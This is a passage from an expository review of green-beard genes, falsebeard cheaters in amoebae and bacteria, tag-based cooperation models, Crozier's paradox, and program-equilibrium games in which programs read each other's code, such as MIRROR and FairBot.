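The argument also depends on the partners being unrelated. *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?* (Biernaskie, West and Gardner, 2011) modelled selection on different genes and found that green beards can be outlaws when relatives interact. Suppose a bearer has a full sibling without the mark. Helping the sibling does not benefit the green-beard gene, because the sibling has no copy of it. But a gene elsewhere in the bearer's genome has a relatedness of 1/2 to the sibling, so selection on that gene favours helping (½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5). The conflict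 therefore arises because the green beard prevents the bearer from helping unmarked relatives, and a successful modifier would make the bearer more generous.

### Cheating in *Dictyostelium*

*Dictyostelium* provides the most direct evidence about falsebeards. A starving amoeba gains by joining the group but staying out of the stalk, where cells die. Two neighbouring genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*, affect which cells stay together. *tgrC1* codes for a surface protein that serves as the mark, and *tgrB1* for the receptor that detects it. The receptor binds the mark properly only if the cells' versions of the two genes match.

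Until 2024, the evidence that these genes cause altruism was indirect. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues tested the idea by altering the receptor. They grew mutant and normal cells separately, labelled them with different fluorescent colours, mixed them in equal numbers and let them starve. They compared each strain's spore count with half of what it produced on its own.

Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues began with a mutant whose receptor was active even without a matching mark. When these mutants were mixed with normal cells, they gathered mainly in the regions that form the stalk, and the normal cells produced about 24 per cent more spores than expected. With a second activating mutation, the increase was about 33 per cent. Neither mutation significantly reduced the mutants' own spore production, which is puzzling if they were sacrificing themselves. The researchers suggest that mixing may have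 recruited cells that would otherwise have stayed out of the group or become neither spore nor stalk. The experiment is good evidence that an active receptor steers cells toward the stalk and benefits their partners, but it did not show that helping reduces the helper's own reproduction.

Deleting *tgrB1* had the opposite effect. Mutants without the gene still had the mark but could not detect it in others. When they were mixed with normal cells, the normal cells built the tip and the stalk, while the mutants were largely absent from both and many became spores. The mutants produced 1.4 million spores in the mixture, up from fewer than 200,000 alone, while the normal cells produced 24 per cent fewer than expected. When Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues mixed them with the mutants whose receptor was always active, they did equally well and their partners' output fell by about 37 per cent.

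To test whether the mark mattered, the researchers gave some laboratory cells the versions of both genes from a wild strain called QS31. Cells without *tgrB1* gained at the expense of partners with the same version of the mark, whether laboratory or wild, but not at the expense of partners with the other version. Cells that lacked both genes, and so had no mark, did not cheat either.

#### A falsebeard with a working receptor

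Cells without *tgrB1* fit the definition of a falsebeard, but they have also lost the ability to recognise the mark. Lehmann, Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Going against the family*, found a clearer case in another gene, *rapgapB*. In an earlier search, researchers had randomly mutated a strain that stopped developing early because its *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* did not match, then looked for cells that developed normally again. The strongest result was a set of mutations in *rapgapB*, which suggested that it acts in the same pathway.

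Lehmann and colleagues deleted *rapgapB* from otherwise normal cells and mixed them with an equal number of normal cells. The mutants were almost absent from the front of the moving slug, where stalk cells come from, and largely absent from the finished stalk. In the mixture, they produced about 14 times as many spores as they did alone. They produced 12 per cent more spores than the normal cells, but this difference was not statistically significant in three repetitions, and the normal cells' output did not fall significantly.

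An older strain with a disrupted *rapgapB* was more harmful. It produced 35 per cent more spores than the normal cells, whose output fell by more than half. Lehmann and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two strains. Both gained from the presence of normal cells, but it is still uncertain how much a falsebeard of this kind harms its partners.

The mutants' recognition system still worked. With QS31 versions of the mark and receptor, they produced almost 11 times as many spores when mixed with matching partners as they did alone. When mixed with partners that did not match, the two strains formed almost completely separate structures, and neither produced significantly more or fewer spores. Deleting *rapgapB* therefore closely resembles the modifier Gardner and West imagined, a change outside the green-beard genes that stops the helping but leaves the mark.

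#### Why the mutants stay rare

On their own, most cells without *rapgapB* stop developing partway, and a few form small fruiting bodies with short, gnarled stalks. The gene has several functions, which biologists call pleiotropy, so a mutation that keeps a cell out of the stalk also disrupts its other functions. Linkage makes it hard to lose the helping and keep the mark, whereas pleiotropy of this kind means that doing so harms the cell.

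The spore counts allow a rough estimate of the mutant's disadvantage. Suppose a mutant produces 1 unit of spores alone and 14 in an equal mixture, while a normal cell produces 12.5 either way. A rare mutant would then have to develop in such mixtures about 88 per cent of the time to match a normal cell's average output. In nature, the cells in a fruiting body are usually closely related, so a mutant's descendants would often have no normal cells to exploit.

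Consistent with this, Lehmann and colleagues report that none of the *rapgapB* mutations from the earlier search appear in the genomes of wild strains. *rapgapB* ranks 7,376th among the species' genes for variability, while *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* rank 15th and 34th. They conclude that selection removes harmful versions of *rapgapB*, which would keep this kind of falsebeard from spreading.

But a second mutation can undo much of the damage. *Mutual suppression between mutations in the Dictyostelium Greenbeard pathway restores wild-type development* (2025) reports that cells lacking both *rapgapB* and *tgrB1* develop well and produce spores, as do cells lacking both *rapgapB* and *tgrC1*. A cell lacking both *rapgapB* and *tgrB1* would still have the mark. If it also avoided the stalk when mixed with normal cells, it could spread much more easily than either single mutant.

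### Many-coloured green beards

Falsebeard amoebae gain only from partners with a matching mark, so when a population has many versions of the mark, each falsebeard can exploit only some of the helpers. Biologists call these versions "colours" and call a green beard with many of them "polychromatic".

Gruenheit and colleagues studied 20 strains of *Dictyostelium* from one site in North Carolina and found 18 versions each of *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*. When they mixed the strains in pairs, the cells sorted significantly into different fruiting bodies in 167 of 207 mixtures. Sorting had almost no correlation with genetic distance across the whole genome (0.09), although kin recognition would predict more sorting between less related strains. Its correlation with distance at the two *tgr* genes was 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. They also measured how strongly the proteins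 of four strains bound to one another in the laboratory. Strains whose proteins bound more weakly sorted more, with a correlation of −0.98, although four strains give only six pairs.

This variety may have benefits unrelated to falsebeards. Strains that separate on soil mostly stay mixed on agar. Gruenheit and colleagues found that slugs made from such pairs travelled less far than expected from how each strain performed alone. Because mismatched cells move poorly together, choosing a matching partner could be worthwhile even if no cells cheated.

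#### When variety limits cheating

Variety in the mark can limit cheating only under certain conditions. Suppose a population is 50 per cent red helpers, 10 per cent blue helpers and 40 per cent blue falsebeards, and helpers help only their own colour. With b = 3 and c = 1, red helpers average 1.0, blue falsebeards 0.3 and blue helpers −0.2. Blue falsebeards do better than blue helpers but worse than red helpers, because so few blue helpers remain to exploit.

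If red helpers are only 5 per cent of the population, with 50 per cent blue helpers and 45 per cent blue falsebeards, they average 0.1, while blue helpers average 0.55 and blue falsebeards 1.5. The red helpers have no falsebeards to support, but they seldom meet anyone who will help them. They would do better than blue falsebeards only if they were more than one and a half times as common as blue helpers.

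A rare colour does better in a population divided into patches, because some patches will by chance contain its helpers without its falsebeards, and those helpers can outgrow a colour that is supporting cheats. *Dictyostelium* may also have a way to preserve rare colours. *Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating* describes an experiment in which one cell in 1,000 had a mark that did not match the others. The rare cells moved to the edge of the group early in development, but later reappeared in the slugs and among the spores. Recognition apparently weakens late in development, so a cell that matches no others can still leave offspring.

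Stilwell, Lowe and Buckling (2018) tested the theory with bacteria in *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases pyoverdine, a molecule that collects iron but takes resources to make. Any cell with the right receptor can take up the iron, so the system is much like an obligate-helping green beard. Stilwell and colleagues took two strains with different types of pyoverdine, grew each in the laboratory until a mutant appeared that had stopped producing it, and used these mutants as cheats.

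In pairwise contests in broth, each cheat eliminated its own strain's producers in all six repetitions. The cheats died out in 11 of 12 contests against the other strain's producers. When both producers competed alongside one cheat, the producer without a matching cheat took over every time. Each cheat harmed only its own type, as the theory requires. When both producers and both cheats competed in well-mixed broth, the cheats outcompeted both producers, as the theory also predicts.

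The theory's main prediction, that patches would preserve both types, failed. On agar plates and in compost, where cells stay closer to their neighbours, one producer came to dominate. Stilwell and colleagues conclude that cheats may do less to maintain the variety of pyoverdines than the theory suggests. An experiment with only two types is a limited test, since one strain may have been better suited to the conditions. But it shows that variety can disappear even when each cheat can exploit only one type.

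Cheats can also adapt to exploit several types. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) reports that pyoverdine producers and non-producers often live together in *Pseudomonas* communities from soil and ponds. The producers made different types of pyoverdine, which protected them from non-producers with the wrong receptors. But the non-producers had genes for several receptors, so they could use pyoverdine from more than one kind of neighbour. A falsebeard amoeba with two different sets of *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* could presumably also exploit two types, since Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues note that *Dictyostelium* cells with two sets cooperate with partners of both types.

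## Tag-based cooperation, where label and behaviour are separate

A green beard resists falsebeards only as long as something links its mark to helping. Many labels lack that link, so a newcomer can pick up a local accent, wear a hat of the right colour or put the right name in a message header without behaving like others who have the same label. In models of tag-based cooperation, each individual has a tag and a rule for treating others based on their tags, and either can change without the other.

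### The tolerance model

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod built the best-known model of this kind in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (2001). They asked whether helping could evolve among agents that rarely meet twice and know nothing about each other's past, and so cannot return favours or earn reputations.

The simulated population has 100 agents, each with a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of zero or more. An agent donates to a partner if their tags differ by no more than the agent's own tolerance. For example, an agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.03 donates to agents with tags from 0.47 to 0.53. Each donation lowers the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raises the partner's by 1. Because tolerances differ, an agent may donate to another that would not donate to it.

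In each generation, every agent gets three chances to donate, each time to an agent picked at random. The program then compares each agent's score with that of another random agent and gives an offspring to whichever scored higher. The lowest scorer leaves no offspring. On average, an agent in the middle leaves one and the highest scorer leaves two. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and tolerance, but one in ten gets a new tag, and one in ten gets a small random change in tolerance, typically about 0.01 up or down. The program sets any negative tolerance to zero. Riolo and colleagues point out that the same steps could represent learning, with agents copying the tag and tolerance of others that do better.

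They ran the model 30 times for 30,000 generations each. On average, agents donated at 73.6 per cent of their opportunities.

Each run began with random tags and tolerances. Two random tags are a third apart on average, so agents at first donated about two-thirds of the time. Agents with low tolerance did best, because they received help from tolerant agents and gave little. By generation 70 of a typical run, the average tolerance had fallen from 0.5 to 0.02 and the donation rate to 43 per cent. But some small groups happened to have similar tags, so their members still helped one another. One such group grew until it made up 75 to 80 per cent of the population, and the donation rate rose again.

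No group stayed dominant permanently. When nearly everyone an agent meets has the same tag, the agent's tolerance makes little difference, so selection on tolerance is weak. Random changes then push tolerance upward, because it cannot go below zero. The average tolerance in a dominant group rose from 0.010 when the group became dominant to 0.027 when it lost dominance.

High tolerance leaves a group open to exploitation. Suppose everyone has a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.03, except one mutant with a tag of 0.52 and a tolerance of 0.005. The others donate to the mutant, but it donates to none of them. Its average payoff is 3 per generation, while theirs is 2.7. Its offspring inherit its tag, so they donate to one another and also receive donations from the old group, which they soon replace. The donation rate drops sharply during the changeover and then recovers. This happened twice in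 the first 500 generations of the typical run.

The donation rate depends heavily on the number of chances to donate and on the cost:

| Chances to donate per generation | Cost (benefit = 1) | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 73.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 79.2% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 73.5% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.7% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.2% |

The jump between two chances and three depends partly on how agents reproduce. In the main version, the agent with the higher score wins the comparison, however small its lead. Riolo and colleagues also tried a version in which the probability of copying a better agent was proportional to the difference in scores. With a single chance to donate, the donation rate was then 49 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent in the main version.

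### Agents that could not refuse

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that the model forced agents with identical tags to help each other. The difference between identical tags is zero and tolerance can't be less than zero, so an agent always donates to a partner with its own tag. Such partners were common. Ten generations after a group became dominant, 97 per cent of its members had the same tag on average. A mutant whose tag differed slightly from a group's could exploit that group, but the model had no true falsebeards, which would take help from agents with their own tag and refuse to return it.

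Roberts and Sherratt reran the simulation, changing only the minimum tolerance, which they set slightly below zero. Agents with negative tolerance donated to nobody, and the average donation rate fell from 73.6 per cent to 1.48 per cent. Agents with the same tag now faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which those that took help without giving it did best. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that the original model assumed cooperation between similar agents rather than producing it.

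In a reply printed with the objection, Riolo and colleagues accepted that their agents always donated to partners with identical tags, and they reproduced the collapse. But they found that cooperation could return if fewer mutations produced agents that never donate. Cooperation also emerged when they added a separate trait that switched donating on or off. The amount of cooperation depended on the rate of such mutations, the number of pairings, how much donors gave up and the way agents reproduced. They gave no donation rates for these versions, so it is hard to tell how much of the original result survived.

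A rough calculation shows why the mutation rate matters so much. In Roberts and Sherratt's version, one offspring in ten has a random change to its tolerance. If the tolerance starts at 0.01, about 16 per cent of these changes would take it below zero, so a group of 80 such agents would produce more than one new non-donor per generation. If only one offspring in 10,000 became a non-donor, the group would produce one about every 125 generations and have far longer to grow and found new groups.

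Roberts and Sherratt were right about the original simulation, whose donation rate of 73.6 per cent is little evidence about tags that a falsebeard can carry. In later joint work, Axelrod (2005) described the 2001 result as holding "if bias in favor of similar others is assumed", and reported that without such a bias tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation. However, the collapse to 1.48 per cent also comes from a single set of mutation rates. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) reports that later research found cooperation can predominate without forced helping if tags mutate faster than strategies.

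### Tags as cheap talk

If two players meet only once and each chooses deliberately, a tag does not help them cooperate. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to tags in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. In their game, each player submits a tag, which is a number from 1 to 100, and a policy, which is a rule specifying whether to help a partner with each possible tag. Each policy receives the other player's tag, and the policies then play a prisoner's dilemma once.

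In every Nash equilibrium of this game, both players refuse to help anyone. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose Ann's policy is to help partners with Bob's tag. She could keep her own tag and change her policy to refuse him. Bob's policy depends only on her tag, so he would treat her as before, and she would no longer give up anything to help him. Neither player therefore helps the other in equilibrium.

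Ann's policy also cannot help partners with a tag that Bob did not choose. If it helped anyone with tag 7, Bob could switch to tag 7 and receive the benefit while still refusing to help her. Both policies must therefore refuse every tag. The same argument holds if policies help with some probability.

An AI agent's announcement that it belongs to a cooperative group is also cheap talk if any agent could make the same announcement. The argument would fail if changing an agent's policy also changed what its partner saw. Oesterheld and colleagues go on to study games of that kind, in which players learn how similar their policies are.

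### How tags come and go

Evolving populations can still cooperate some of the time, because they need not settle into an equilibrium. Suppose a fifth of a large population has a red tag and helps others with red tags, while everyone else helps nobody. The red tag spreads as a green beard would. But red falsebeards, which have the tag but don't help, spread faster than the helpers, until so few helpers are left that a red tag no longer brings any benefit.

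Suppose one of the remaining helpers has an offspring with a new blue tag that helps only others with blue tags. It loses nothing by this policy while no one else has a blue tag, because it never meets anyone it would help. If it happens to leave several offspring, most will inherit both the blue tag and the helping, so they will gain from meeting one another. The blue tag can then spread as the red one did, until blue falsebeards appear. Oesterheld and colleagues call this kind of cooperation dynamic, meaning that it lasts only because the mix of tags and policies keeps changing. *The Emergence of Symbiotic Groups Resulting From Skill-Differentiation and Tags* describes the same sequence in several earlier models, and calls the initial handful of helpers a "seed".

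This is why Riolo and colleagues distinguished the stability of cooperation within one tag group from the rate of cooperation in the whole population. They agreed that falsebeards can invade any group, but the overall rate depends on how long each group lasts and how soon another replaces it. Groups last longer when tags are hard to copy, and they suggested languages and accents as possible examples. File-sharing networks can follow a similar cycle when people who download without contributing spoil one network and the contributors start another.

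For a new tag to spread this way, offspring must usually inherit the tag along with the behaviour. Flaig and Houy (2021), in *Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels*, compared inherited tags with random ones. Their agents lived on a grid and played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. When offspring inherited their parent's tag and the benefit of help was large, agents that helped only their own tag became the most common type, forming patches of relatives with the same tag. When each offspring got a random tag, this type lost its advantage. If helping took 1 unit of payoff from the helper and gave the partner 4.2, almost 40 per cent of agents with random tags helped only partners with a different tag, although such high levels occurred only in a narrow range of conditions. Random tags are unrelated to ancestry, so they are a poor guide to a neighbour's behaviour.

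### Beard colours and Crozier's paradox

Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, found a case in which loose linkage between tag and behaviour makes cooperation more likely, even though it makes falsebeards more common. In their model, individuals have one of several beard colours and either help those with the same colour or help nobody, and offspring tend to stay near their parents. As McAvity and colleagues summarise the results, helping was fairly stable provided that offspring did not always inherit colour and behaviour together, and there was more helping when there were more colours.

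Loose linkage between colour and behaviour can help cooperation because some descendants of helpers will have another colour and still be helpers. If colour and behaviour always stay together, red helpers can have only red descendants, and red falsebeards nearby can go on exploiting them. A rare colour is especially useful, since the few neighbours that share it are probably close relatives and therefore probably helpers too.

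McAvity and colleagues also found that having more tags helped cooperation in their own grid model, in which agents responded to a neighbour's tag without comparing it with their own. When helpers gave up less than a quarter of what recipients gained, about 90 per cent of agents cooperated, however many tags there were. When helpers gave up more than half, cooperation disappeared with one, two or four tags. With eight tags it remained high on average but varied widely between runs. Researchers have used similar grid models to study ethnocentrism, in which agents help their own group and refuse to help others.

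Jansen and van Baalen took their result to mean that green-beard genes could be much more widespread than biologists had assumed. Gardner and West reply that the model shows kin recognition rather than green beards, since the colour and the helping come from different genes and a shared colour is useful because it indicates shared ancestry. On this view, the model is interesting because it solves Crozier's paradox, an old problem about how kin recognition can last.

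If Gardner and West are right, beard colours promote helping among neighbours that are already likely to be relatives, and the model is no evidence that unrelated strangers could use the colours in the same way. Their reading fits the model well, because helping depends on offspring staying near their parents.

#### The paradox

R. H. Crozier argued in 1986 that genetic kin recognition tends to destroy the variety it depends on, a problem now called Crozier's paradox. Scott explains in *Crozier's paradox and kin recognition* that individuals with common tags are more likely to meet others who recognise and help them, so those tags become more common. Suppose 80 per cent of a population has a red tag, 20 per cent has a blue one, and everyone helps partners with the same tag. With b = 3, c = 1 and random meetings, red individuals average 1.6 and blue ones 0.4, so blue disappears. Once everyone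 is red, a shared tag does not indicate kinship.

Falsebeards have the opposite effect on variety, because they make common tags less valuable.

Crozier himself thought that selection for something else must preserve the variety of tags. In *Crozier's paradox revisited* (2013), Holman, van Zweden and colleagues investigated one possibility, that animals prefer mates with tags unlike their own. Individuals with rare tags would then have more potential mates, which could make up for receiving less help. *Social evolution* (2007) used the paradox to explain why so many animals seem unable to recognise their kin, and described genetic kin recognition as inherently unstable.

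Later research from the University of Oxford is more optimistic. *Solving ‘Crozier’s paradox’ shows genetic kin recognition can evolve easily* explains the proposed solution with surnames. Two people with a very common surname are unlikely to be related, but two people called Fernsby probably are. Rare tags are therefore better evidence of kinship, and this advantage can preserve them.

As a simplified example, suppose an asexual animal meets its neighbours at random. A quarter of them belong to its own clone and share its tag and behaviour, and the rest are strangers. If it has a red tag and 80 per cent of the strangers do too, it helps 85 per cent of its neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, it gives up 0.85 per meeting on average and gets only 0.75 from its clone. Any help from red strangers would come whether or not it helped them, so it would be better off refusing to help. If only 1 per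 cent of strangers share its tag, it gives up about 0.26 and still gets 0.75 from its clone.

Helping therefore declines among animals with the common tag and spreads among those with the rare one. At first, red animals may still do better overall, because many red strangers help them. Once most red animals have stopped helping, those with the rare tag do better and start to replace them. As the rare tag becomes common, it loses this advantage. The cycle resembles the turnover of tags described earlier. But unlike a new tag in a well-mixed population, the rare tag here gains from the start, because a quarter of the animal's neighbours belong to its own clone.

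### Similarity as a distance

Tag-based cooperation is possible in a well-mixed population where cheats can have any tag, if tags and behaviour change at suitable rates. Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008) calculated how large the benefit of helping has to be in *Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity*.

In this model, every individual has a visible trait, or phenotype, represented by a whole number. An offspring usually inherits its parent's number but may be one step higher or lower. Helpers help only those with the same number, and defectors help nobody. An offspring also has a small chance of getting a new strategy at random. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

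The population forms a cluster that wanders along the number line. In a population of 100 where half the offspring move one step, the cluster typically extends about seven steps on either side of its centre, and two random individuals have the same number about 7 per cent of the time. Defectors can share a number with helpers and exploit them. But the cluster keeps moving, and two individuals with the same number are more likely than average to have a recent common ancestor, and so to have the same strategy.

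Antal and colleagues express this advantage with three probabilities. For two random individuals, let z be the chance that they have the same number and g the chance that they have both the same number and the same strategy. Let h be the chance that they have the same number and a third random individual has the same strategy as the first. If having the same number revealed nothing about strategy, g and h would be equal. Selection favours helpers if

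b(g − h) > c(z − h).

In a large population where strategies rarely change and phenotypes change often, z − h and g − h are in the ratio 2 + √3 to √3. The condition then becomes b/c > 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15. The usual example of b = 3 and c = 1 meets it, but b = 2 and c = 1 does not. More frequent strategy changes raise the threshold, which is about 2.57 if one offspring in the whole population is assigned a random strategy every two generations and every offspring's phenotype moves one step.

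These results assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. Passing the threshold means only that helpers make up more than half the population on average over a very long time. It does not mean that nearly everyone helps, or that helpers are safe from defectors at any particular moment. Still, Roberts and Sherratt's objection does not apply, because the model does not force individuals with the same phenotype to help one another. This would also be kin recognition by Gardner and West's definition.

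#### Blurred recognition and more traits

Real animals may be unable to tell an exact match from a near one. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, Kroumi (2026) let helpers also help individuals with slightly different phenotypes, with a probability that falls as the difference grows. Each individual in the model has several traits instead of one, and the difference between two individuals is the total number of steps separating them across all traits.

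Blurring always raises the threshold, because a helper that also helps near matches has more partners, but they are less likely to be helpers. Adding traits always lowers the threshold, because two lineages that change in different traits quickly become distinguishable, which leaves fewer accidental matches.

Kroumi's formula for a very large number of traits makes the effect of blurring easy to calculate. Suppose that in each generation an average of one offspring in the population gets a random strategy and three change phenotype by one step. The thresholds are as follows:

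| Chance of helping someone one step away | b/c needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact matches only) | more than 1.55 |
| 0.14 | more than 1.64 |
| 0.37 | more than 1.89 |
| 0.61 | more than 2.47 |

With fewer traits, all these thresholds would be higher. If recognition becomes so poor that helpers help everyone equally, the threshold rises without limit, as in a population with no tags.

The two mutation rates have opposite effects. If phenotypes rarely change, helpers and defectors share a phenotype for long periods. With only one phenotype change per 100 generations in the whole population, and the other values from the first row of the table, b/c would have to exceed about 188. Frequent phenotype changes give helpers a chance to escape defectors, and with two or more traits they can bring the threshold down almost to 1. Frequent strategy changes raise the threshold because they keep producing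 defectors that share a phenotype with helpers. This agrees with the finding that cooperation can survive in the tolerance model if tags mutate faster than strategies.

Inheritance sets the rates in these models, and individuals cannot choose them. If agents could copy any phenotype they saw, defectors could follow helpers to each new phenotype. A shared phenotype would then be much weaker evidence of common ancestry, and Kroumi's thresholds would no longer apply.

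### The secret handshake

A tag can also be an action. The economist Arthur Robson described this in 1990 and called it the secret handshake. In a population where nobody helps, a mutant might appear that makes a new signal, helps anyone who makes the same signal, and treats everyone else as the others do. If the signal is free, the mutant does no worse than the others when it meets them and better when it meets another of its kind, so the handshake can spread.

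Whether this cooperation lasts depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a second mutant can make the signal, refuse to help, and do even better than the first. This is the falsebeard problem again. Riolo and colleagues cite Robson when they concede that cheats can invade tag groups.

Falsebeards are not a problem when people only need to coordinate. Suppose two hunters get 2 each if they both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. In a population of hare hunters, a handshake could help some individuals switch to hunting stags together. Someone who gave the handshake and then hunted a hare would get 1 instead of 2, so nobody would have a reason to cheat.

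In repeated games, the opening moves can serve as a recognition signal. In his Nautilus article *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?*, Simon DeDeo describes how he and John Miller simulated the evolution of simple programs that played a prisoner's dilemma many times with each partner. One kind of program would take over for hundreds of generations and then collapse. DeDeo and Miller had expected the winner to be tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move.

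The dominant programs had evolved a code for recognising copies of themselves. A program might open with cooperate, cheat, cheat, cooperate, cheat, cooperate. If its partner made the same moves, both would eventually switch to permanent cooperation. If the partner deviated, the program would cheat for the rest of the game. There are 64 sequences of six moves, so a partner choosing at random would rarely match the code. Tit-for-tat died out, along with every other strategy that did not use the code.

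DeDeo attributes the collapse to errors in copying the code, not to falsebeards. Over many generations, these errors built up until the dominant programs no longer recognised one another and began to treat their relatives as enemies. Small changes can therefore break a handshake that requires an exact match, even if nobody fakes it.

People have also designed such codes deliberately. In 2004, a University of Southampton team entered 60 programs in a tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs identified one another by a sequence of opening moves. When two of them recognised each other, one acted as a helper and always cooperated while the other always defected, which raised the other's score and lowered the helper's. Helpers defected against outsiders to lower their scores. Southampton's programs took the top three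 places, while many of the helpers finished near the bottom.

The sacrifice made sense because the team wanted one of its programs to win and did not care how the others did. In this respect, the programs were more like sterile worker ants, which raise the queen's offspring instead of their own, than like strangers with the same tag. A rival program that knew the opening moves that served as the code could have played them too and collected the same points.

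## Recognising a decision rule instead of a label

Copying the Southampton programs' opening moves would not have worked if each program had read the other's full instructions before play began. The Southampton programs could then have detected that a copier was written to take help and give none.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each principal submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's text as input and then decides whether to help. The principals choose their programs independently and cannot change them afterwards.

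Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which players could read their partners' programs but could not recognise one another as individuals, so they could not return favours. If both programs try to predict the other's move by simulating it, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Simulation also seems pointless, because refusing to help scores higher whatever the partner does.

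Howard's answer was a program called MIRROR, which helps if its partner is an identical program and otherwise refuses. In Howard's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two helpers get 2 points each and two refusers get 1 each. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always refuse all play one another once, each MIRROR scores 13, getting 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each refuser. Each refuser scores 9, getting 1 point from each of its nine opponents.

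A program cannot recognise itself just by storing a complete copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's solution was a program made of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the partner's program begins with the quoted text and then repeats it in quotation marks. Howard wrote a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

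Two copies of MIRROR are in equilibrium. If Ann and Bob both submit it in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each gets 2. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program refuses to help and she gets at most 0. When the players could see only tags, Ann could change her policy and keep her tag, but here Bob's program reads the policy itself.

Howard compared MIRROR to a green beard and called it "the extreme case where the 'label' is the gene itself". A falsebeard has the mark but doesn't help, so none can exist when the mark is the program's entire text. Like a facultative helper, MIRROR loses nothing while it is rare, because it refuses every program except its own copies. But a single MIRROR among programs that always refuse gains nothing either, so universal refusal remains an equilibrium.

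The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for such outcomes in 2004. As *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) recounts, his players also submitted a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Tennenholtz then proved a folk theorem, which is what game theorists call a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem precisely. A program game can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to.

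In the donation game, Bob can hold Ann to 0 by refusing to help, and she can do the same to him. If their programs can read each other, any outcome that gives both at least 0 can therefore be an equilibrium, even an unfair one. For example, Ann might help every time and Bob only half the time, which gives Ann 0.5 and Bob 2.5. This cooperation is stable because if either submitted a program other than the expected one, the other's program would refuse to help.

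### Relaxing the exact match

Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to MIRROR creates a second program that behaves the same way but does not match the first, so the two would refuse each other. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), even a comment in the code could have this effect, although comments don't change what a program does. DeDeo's programs collapsed for a similar reason, when copying errors stopped them from recognising their relatives.

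Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that deals with the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed in every other way, much as unrelated bearers of a green beard do. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama proved that a program can recognise a whole family of similar programs, given a suitable rule for what counts as similar. But it cannot recognise members of another family, even if they work on the same principle.

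Ideally, a program would recognise any partner that was going to help, however the partner's principal had written it. No program can do this in every case, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can tell what every possible program will do by examining its text. A program can still help when it confirms that its partner will help, and refuse otherwise.

Caspar Oesterheld found a way for programs to decide by simulating each other without the simulations going on forever. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, his program helps unconditionally with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates its partner and does what the simulated partner does. When two such programs meet, the simulated partner may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them helps without simulating, and the others copy it. If ε is 5 per cent, this takes 19 simulations on average. A program that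 always refuses gets help from Oesterheld's program only 5 per cent of the time, so its average payoff is 0.15 instead of the 2 it could get by helping.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so new simulations start faster than old ones finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot produce every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

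#### Cooperation by proof

FairBot looks for a proof instead of running a simulation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. It never cooperates with a partner that defects, because its proof system cannot prove anything false. The partner's code does not have to resemble FairBot's.

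Two FairBots help each other, although their rule seems circular because each helps only if it can first prove that the other will. The result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots help. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and help, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs then find the proof and help.

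A real program can search only for proofs up to some maximum length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot with such a limit. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is high enough.

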